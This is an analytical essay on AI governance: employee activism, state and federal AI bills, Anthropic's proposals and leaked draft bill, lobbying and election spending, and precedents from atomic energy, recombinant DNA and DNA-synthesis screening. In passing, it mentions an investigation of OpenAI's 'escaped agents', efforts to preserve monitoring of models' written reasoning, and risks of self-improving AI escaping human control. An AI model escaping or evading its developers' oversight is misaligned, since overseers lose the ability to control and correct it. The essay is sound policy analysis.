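The signatories were asking the Trump administration to cooperate internationally on AI, which it was trying to manage alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the letter appeared, the administration had spent two months restricting new models and selectively allowing their release, with few published rules. The administration had also argued that international governance of AI would hobble the United States against China.

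In September, the Center for American Progress urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss pacing in their AI talks that month (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A day later, Leicht and Singer warned that most institutions, including governments, could not keep up with AI (*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). By early October, OpenAI had signed an accord with the president. An accord between the US government and an American company falls short of the international effort the signatories requested.

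Employees' activism has also irritated some officials. One source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy, though a White House official called it an incredible partner. Policymakers complained that they couldn't predict which proposals AI companies would support or oppose. A legislator who wants technical help from an AI company may not know whether its executives or its researchers speak for it.

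Legal limits on the speed of AI research were still proposals at the start of December, when *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) discussed Amodei's latest plan for such a limit. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, so any statute would have to pass a different Congress from the one in office when the employees signed.

### What the signatories have done since

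Some of the design work began outside the companies. A week after the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It proposes ways to control when US companies develop AI above a given level of capability. They called the ideas tentative and suggested that domestic rules might come first and later expand into an international agreement. The five outsiders spent most of a week on the proposals, and a few of the thousand signatories could presumably have done something similar with better knowledge of how their companies train models.

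Signatories were more visible as critics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that racing ahead whatever the consequences seemed "absurd" given the stakes. Jacob Coxon, who had signed as an Anthropic researcher, resigned that month and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. Resigning is strong evidence of conviction, but it does not create an institution, and it removes a critic from the company he knew from the inside.

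Pressure from staff has changed what OpenAI's leaders do in politics. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe how Brockman abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees told Curi that they had also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI says its positions come mainly from what it sees in its own technology. Its executives were also responding to safety incidents and a public backlash, so it is uncertain how much the employees contributed.

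On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It did not say that it had fired anyone for signing the letter, which 394 of its employees had signed by then. The three dispute the allegations in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They warned that the firings might have a "chilling" effect on remaining employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

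Two of them had been doing work close to institution-building. By their account, Balesni was coordinating an effort by several companies to agree on limits that would preserve people's ability to check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning (monitorability). He believed senior people at OpenAI supported this, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents. He says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing at the time.

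OpenAI says the three broke the "deep level of trust" that keeping its systems safe requires, and outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. AI companies need to protect secrets, and some information about a dangerous model could help an attacker. But Balesni's project was the kind of voluntary mechanism Schulman had asked for, and nobody can negotiate a limit among several companies without talking to people outside their own company.

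Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. Without clear rules, an engineer who gets a request for help from an outside evaluator has to guess whether she could lose her job for agreeing.

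## What AI companies have done to build or resist rules

An AI company can do far more than its engineers can to create or prevent governance institutions. It can hire lobbyists, give legislators a draft bill, pay for election advertising and decide when to train its next model. Executives at most of the large companies have said that AI needs regulation, but they have disagreed about particular bills.

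### Four state bills

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. A year later California's legislators were debating SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophes. Early versions would also have created a state agency to oversee those developers. OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the sponsor in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could push engineers to leave the state. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta objected that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with models that anyone could download.

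In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if its sponsor dropped the new agency and most penalties for companies that had not yet caused harm. The sponsor accepted much of this. The company best known for favouring AI regulation thus helped remove a regulator from the bill, though the amended version kept a smaller board. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it in September.

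In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributes his mixed feelings about SB 1047 to the danger of writing rules too early, which he had seen in Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that a fixed list of requirements can miss some of the biggest risks while the items that hardly matter take up 95 percent of the effort. A statute is also harder to revise than a company's policy. Anthropic therefore backed laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, hoping legislators would learn from the disclosures what to regulate next.

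| Bill | Outcome | Anthropic | Other companies and industry money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Asked for amendments, then judged the benefits probably greater than the costs | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Supported it | OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements; Meta called it a positive step after he signed it |
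| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Supported it | OpenAI welcomed it after the governor signed it; an industry-funded political network spent millions against its co-author |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed it in July 2026 | Supported it | The same network wants a national law that would override state rules like this one |

What companies said about a bill before the vote is more informative than their praise after a governor signed it, because a company gives up nothing by praising a law that has already passed. The evidence that Anthropic supported the three later laws also comes partly from Amodei's own account. In mid-2025, his co-founder Jack Clark complained that the RAISE Act's fines could hurt smaller companies, and New York later reduced them.

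### What OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted instead

Companies that resisted state laws mostly said they preferred federal ones. When the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan in March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with a federal office and get relief from state AI laws in return. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. It added that businesses deploying a model are often better placed than its developer to understand the risks of a particular use. Engineers in the middle of the supply chain told interviewers much the same thing about responsibility for harm, but Google used the point to argue about what the law should require.

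Google told the Commerce Department in 2023 that it preferred existing regulators, with advice from the standards agency NIST, to a new "Department of AI". This implies that most of the institutions AI needs already exist. The approach is sensible for lending, where a bank regulator knows more than a new AI agency would. It is less clear which existing regulator would test a general-purpose model for the ability to escape its developer's control.

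Meta has resisted more openly. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that it would not sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. In September 2025 Meta launched its own political committee to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

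Since 2025, OpenAI has endorsed its employees' request for pacing tools and signed an accord with the president. But Congress has been slow to pass the federal law that OpenAI and Google preferred to state laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress had overridden state laws before debating a replacement, companies would have had no binding rules on frontier models in the meantime.

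### Anthropic's June proposals

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over some of the work. It did not describe the body's powers at the time, but was much more specific two months later.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, proposes federal rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The rules would apply only to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish test results and regular risk reports, secure their models against theft, and pay at least one independent evaluator to review their work.

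The evaluations would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. A company that broke the rules would face penalties tied to its worldwide revenue, with higher penalties for repeated violations.

Amodei models this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He would let either a government agency or private organisations do the testing, provided the government authorised the private ones, inspected them and held them to standards. He also wants safeguards against officials using this power to reward or punish particular companies.

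Anthropic said Congress should override state law only by passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and should leave states free to regulate other matters such as child safety.

Anthropic published other proposals at the same time. One part of the framework suggests ways to help society withstand attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. The company admitted that it had less to offer on systems that escape control. A separate economic framework deals with job losses, for which Amodei's ideas include wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He promised "substantial financial backing" for the proposals but did not name a sum.

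Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Whatever its motives, Anthropic was now proposing a design for the institution itself, including what powers it would have and which companies it would supervise, Anthropic among them.

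### The draft bill

Some congressional offices wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill. Anthropic wrote a draft and shared it confidentially with a few of them, according to Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

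Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft used the same thresholds for computation and revenue as the June framework. But the draft made it much harder to block a dangerous model. Under the June framework, if an evaluator found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, the government could rely on that finding to block the release.

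*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a longer procedure in the draft. The evaluator would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and make its own case that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. If Commerce won, the court could halt the model for 45 days. No other agency could suspend the model.

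Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Hashim points out that evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves, without a licence or any standards to meet (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

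The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm the model could do without an order.

Both bills would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so Anthropic had drafted a bill that would displace the three state laws it had helped to pass. The draft also failed the condition Anthropic had set in June, that a law should override the states only if it was at least as strong as the framework. The framework called for government and industry to set standards for evaluators, but the draft would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set any.

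Cimino replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Hashim considered the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, likewise found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing.

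Hashim thinks a company targeted by a capricious administration wrote the draft. There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an official with a grudge could misuse a power to block a company's products. But judges can check an agency's decisions even if Congress doesn't let evaluators certify themselves.

### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic's spending rose to $1.97 million and OpenAI's to $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*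 (2026).

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. *OpenAI Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* gives second-quarter figures of $5.99 million for Meta, $4.36 million for Amazon, $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft. Meta again spent the most of any Big Tech company in the third quarter, with $5.9 million, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. These totals include lobbying on taxes, trade and many other issues besides AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work alone in 2025.

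Lobbying totals show how much a company spent, but not whether it lobbied for or against rules such as stricter audits. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues.

Election spending is easier to interpret because donors chose between two networks with different aims. Leading the Future supports light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its large donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

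*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. A restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly if it pays for work that other donations would have covered.

In total, this spending far exceeds the two companies' lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterm elections. Stan cites a tracker that puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The first figure measures donations, which groups can save or spend on other work. Leading the Future, for example, finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent.

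The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary of Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, about two fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Bores money. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

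In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), Stan had earlier written that the committees backed by OpenAI figures and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A state legislator who watched the Bores race might decide to work on something other than AI, even though another supporter of AI safety won the seat. Such deterrence would be hard to detect because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

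The spending achieved little in the general election. Most Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest amount on a competitive race, on a Senate candidate in South Carolina who also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But lobbying has kept growing. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a spike in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

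### Bodies that companies set up themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for biological and cyber risks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum also helped create the AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers to study how to evaluate models. Companies and philanthropists started the fund with just over $10 million, roughly one-eighteenth of the political giving that Campaign Legal Center counted.

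These products are useful, and the reports would help a regulator that had to write testing standards from scratch. The Forum has contributed expertise and information, but it has not changed who holds legal authority, and it cannot inspect its members, delay a release or fine anyone.

Individual companies' policies have arguably done more for public institutions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out what safeguards the company would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI, Google and Meta later published their own frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework, and New York has passed a similar requirement. Legislators found it easier to require these frameworks because the leading companies already knew how to write them.

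In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He is not neutral, but the spread of safety frameworks fits his account.

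In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access to the company much as employees do, and it has begun working with some. The accord that OpenAI signed with the White House recommends similar steps across the industry. Companies can still end this access, because no law yet requires them to provide it.

### Restraint without a law

The Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed Anthropic to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, whatever competitors did. In February 2026 the company dropped that unilateral commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that such promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

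Kaplan reasons like a player in the prisoner's dilemma, and he may well be right. His reasoning also means that companies are most likely to abandon a voluntary commitment when competition is most intense, which is when other people most need to rely on it.

Anthropic then slowed down anyway. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new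 frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project wanted a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. The forecasters think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so they expect an international agreement would be needed.

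Anthropic also set the standard for ending its training delay, decides whether it has met that standard, and can resume training when it likes. Amodei seems to accept that this arrangement is not enough. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers the announcement along with Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include limits on the speed of AI research.

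Twelve days before the essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised and released a statement in which critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, and the statement soon passed 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible.

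The statement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It contrasts the company's "safety" branding with what the organisers call a reckless attempt to consolidate power. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic had presented self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

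The February change and the amendments Anthropic sought to SB 1047 give the last two charges some basis. The two sides dispute whether those amendments weakened the bill or made it workable.

Amodei's November essay contains Anthropic's fullest answer to the accusation that it is racing. He writes that the Race to the Top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has "surely" handled this tension imperfectly but has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

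Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. On that view, Anthropic's work on legislation matters more than the care it takes over its own models.

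### What the record can show about motive

A company might take many of these actions either to protect the public or to protect its business. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier companies already followed. Supporting the bill therefore required little of Anthropic, and may have reassured customers while binding less careful rivals. The support may still have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of sincerity.

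The June framework is somewhat better evidence because it would give officials a power they could use against Anthropic's own products. It also exempts smaller developers, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the accusation that Anthropic wants to crush new competitors. A subtler version might still fit, because a smaller rival that grew past the threshold would have to meet requirements that Anthropic had helped to write and was already set up to meet.

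Confidential documents can reveal more than essays because a company doesn't expect the public to read them. Anthropic asked for less in its draft bill than it had asked for in public four months earlier. A company that was only pretending to want strict rules might do this, but so might a sincere one that doubted whether Congress would pass anything stronger, or feared what this administration would do with the power. The drafts and letters that OpenAI, Google and Meta have sent to legislators in confidence might look better or worse, but nobody has leaked a comparable set. It would be unfair to judge Anthropic more harshly only because one of its documents became public.

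A company's conduct also combines the decisions of people who disagree. Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future while some OpenAI employees funded its opponents, and Altman came to doubt that such spending worked. There may be no single answer to what OpenAI wants, so it is more practical to ask who could commit the company to something and whether a successor could undo that commitment.

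A company would provide stronger evidence if it kept supporting a provision after it became burdensome, particularly one that burdened it more than its rivals. Anthropic did not support its pause commitment for that long. It has another opportunity in its promised revision of the draft bill, which legislators can check for the standards for evaluators that Anthropic called for in June.

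## How scientists in other fields helped to build rules for their technology

Scientists and companies in other fields have helped make rules for their own technology, and in three cases enough time has passed to see the results. Physicists campaigned over atomic energy after the Second World War, biologists paused some of their own experiments in the 1970s, and companies that make DNA to order agreed in 2009 to check what their customers were buying.

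### The atomic scientists

In October 1945, two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic research. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could have faced up to ten years in prison. According to the American Physical Society, many physicists thought the bill threatened their entire discipline. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, lobbied against the bill in Washington. They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that atomic weapons needed international control.

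The scientists disagreed about the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, three of the project's leading figures, found it acceptable. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, complained about it.

In November 1945 the campaigners founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small Washington office with one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. *Nuclear Protest Movements* puts its membership at about 3,000 at its height. Members gave up research time, and TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE*, a report from the period, describes a few scientists who talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. But the campaign did not require anyone to stop working on the bomb, which already existed.

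Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, objected that it was weak on security and would put atomic weapons in civilian custody. The Senate approved it anyway in June 1946, as Atomic Archive recounts, and Truman signed it in August. The Atomic Energy Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army.

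The evidence is better that scientists stopped the first bill, May-Johnson, than that they shaped the second, McMahon's, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. TIME reported in 1945 that the House committee, flooded with scientists' protests, had begun overhauling May-Johnson. The Federation of American Scientists' own account, *Our History*, calls the Federation "instrumental" in the Act's passage, but by the time Congress voted on McMahon's bill, the scientists had powerful allies, among them the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and a large federation of trade unions. The two bills were also more alike than the campaign suggested. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that May-Johnson provided for civilian control too, and that an amendment to McMahon's bill added a committee of military officers to advise the new commission.

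The Act also imposed much of the secrecy that the scientists had campaigned against. It stopped the United States from sharing nuclear technology with other countries and required the FBI to investigate any scientist who wanted access to the commission's information, according to *United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois, had helped to create the commission by campaigning for McMahon's bill, but this gave him no control over it. Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield* that by the spring of 1948 he was writing to the commission's chairman about "grave shortcomings" in its leadership, which he blamed on its fear of offending conservatives in Congress and the armed forces.

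The Act also did not protect the public as a modern regulator might. A single commission built weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split these jobs between two agencies in 1974.

International control of atomic energy failed. The United States proposed an international atomic authority to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections and penalties that it could not veto while the Americans still had atomic bombs, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. American scientists could lobby their senators and publish warnings in newspapers, but they had no such influence over the Soviet government.

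### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, called him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment.

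*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how a private worry about recombinant DNA became a formal assignment. At a research conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, participants learned that an enzyme could splice together DNA of different origins, and two of them asked for a discussion of the hazards. The chairs found about half an hour for it in the conference's last half-day, and the participants who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Maxine Singer, one of the chairs, suggested that Paul Berg lead it, and the Academy's president asked him to. Engineers who think someone should design an AI regulator have usually not been asked to work on it.

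Berg's group of seven met for one day in April 1974. Norton Zinder, a member, said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. In July the group asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiments: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to other viral or bacterial DNA. The group also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines.

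In February 1975, seven months into a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, about 150 molecular biologists from thirteen countries met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, reminded them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They agreed on terms for resuming the experiments, and NIH included many of the principles in guidelines it issued in June 1976. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). One biologist whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought the field had concluded that there was never anything to worry about.

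The path from the scientists' proposal to the institution is much easier to trace here than in the atomic case. But the scientists had help from NIH, which paid most of the conference's costs, sent an observer to its planning meeting and employed Singer. Fredrickson was NIH's director when it issued the guidelines, so he is recounting events he took part in.

A 1971 episode in his history shows why the funder mattered. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month, and pressed his superiors to require a written agreement from anyone who received such viruses. NIH paid for much of the field's research, so it could impose conditions on Watson that a junior scientist could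 not, and it eventually adopted precautions of this kind.

Critics of Asilomar usually object that scientists decided who could speak and what they could discuss. Berg chose the final list of guests himself. No organisations had representatives, and the sixteen journalists had to promise not to file stories until the meeting ended. The meeting did not discuss biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the model of scientific self-regulation that people now celebrate as a precedent, rather than the rules it produced.

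On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning all recombinant DNA research, including at Harvard and MIT. The council later appointed a commission, which studied the question for six months and recommended making the NIH guidelines a city ordinance. The council did so, which suggests that residents may have objected less to the content of the rules than to having had no part in making them. According to Fredrickson, scientists and the public had largely made peace only after half a decade of recriminations.

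The guidelines also bound only institutions that took NIH money, so private companies could choose whether to follow them. This mattered little in 1975, when there was hardly an industry to regulate, but in 1976 Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the splicing enzyme, co-founded Genentech to make drugs with the technique.

### Gene synthesis companies

Laboratories can now order DNA online from companies that assemble it chemically. In 2002 researchers used such DNA to build a working poliovirus from its published sequence. Some companies voluntarily began checking orders for dangerous sequences, partly to protect themselves legally. Congress had passed a law in 2004 against making smallpox virus, with penalties of 25 years to life. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the law defined the virus so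 loosely that it arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine, and companies feared that filling an ordinary order could mean assisting in a serious crime. Then, in 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA using an invented company name and a London home address.

That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on safety practices and lobby for better-drafted rules. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

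A second attempt, which lasted, began in 2009 when two large manufacturers proposed a quick automated check of DNA orders with no human experts. This would have been cheaper and less thorough, and they withdrew it within months after critics said it was worse than what many companies already did. In November five companies, including those two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members compare every order with databases of dangerous sequences, have an expert review any match, check who the customer is and keep records for eight years. They spend staff time on this and occasionally lose a sale. One founder told Nathan and Hyams that he had to "stare down" people who thought a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to someone who released it.

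Nathan and Hyams reported in 2022 that the consortium covered only around 80 percent of orders. Its five founders had already claimed about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity in their launch statement, Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts membership at roughly 80 percent "of the industry". Capacity, orders and industry are different things, and the share has stayed the same for over a decade while the market changed, so it looks more like a repeated estimate than a new measurement. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, says only that the consortium represents the majority of world capacity.

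Even if the 80 percent figure is accurate, a few large members could be filling most orders while most companies stay outside. There are roughly 200 gene synthesis providers worldwide, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), and a terrorist needs only one that does not screen orders. IFP's model of such a buyer suggests that screening achieves little until more than half of companies do it, and works well once about 70 to 80 percent do. In 2025, IFP researchers had a short piece of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

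Companies outside the consortium have a commercial reason not to screen. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* explains that the company pays for screening while society gets the security. IFP cites a study that put the cost of checking one customer at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. Cheaper checks reduce the incentive not to screen, but a company still saves money by skipping them.

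Some companies that screen DNA orders have asked governments to solve this collective action problem by requiring every supplier to screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call it relatively rare for an industry to support requirements on itself. They also warn of regulatory capture, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI joined other technology executives and scientists in signing the *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, which asked legislators to make screening compulsory. He had good reason to sign, because AI could help people design dangerous sequences. But the rule would bind DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, which fits Nathan and Hyams's observation that researchers often have the most to say about governing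 neighboring fields.

Governments have moved slowly. In December 2006, a US advisory board recommended requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. Officials instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010, partly because it could change with the science and would not need a new regulatory apparatus. The industry's standards made that choice easier. The government introduced a funding requirement in 2024, but a new administration ordered its replacement the next year.

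The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* From October 2027, when the policy is fully in force, recipients of federal life science funding must buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (DNA's chemical letters). An institution that breaks the rule can lose its funding for up to five years. NIST will test the screening tools if it gets the money.

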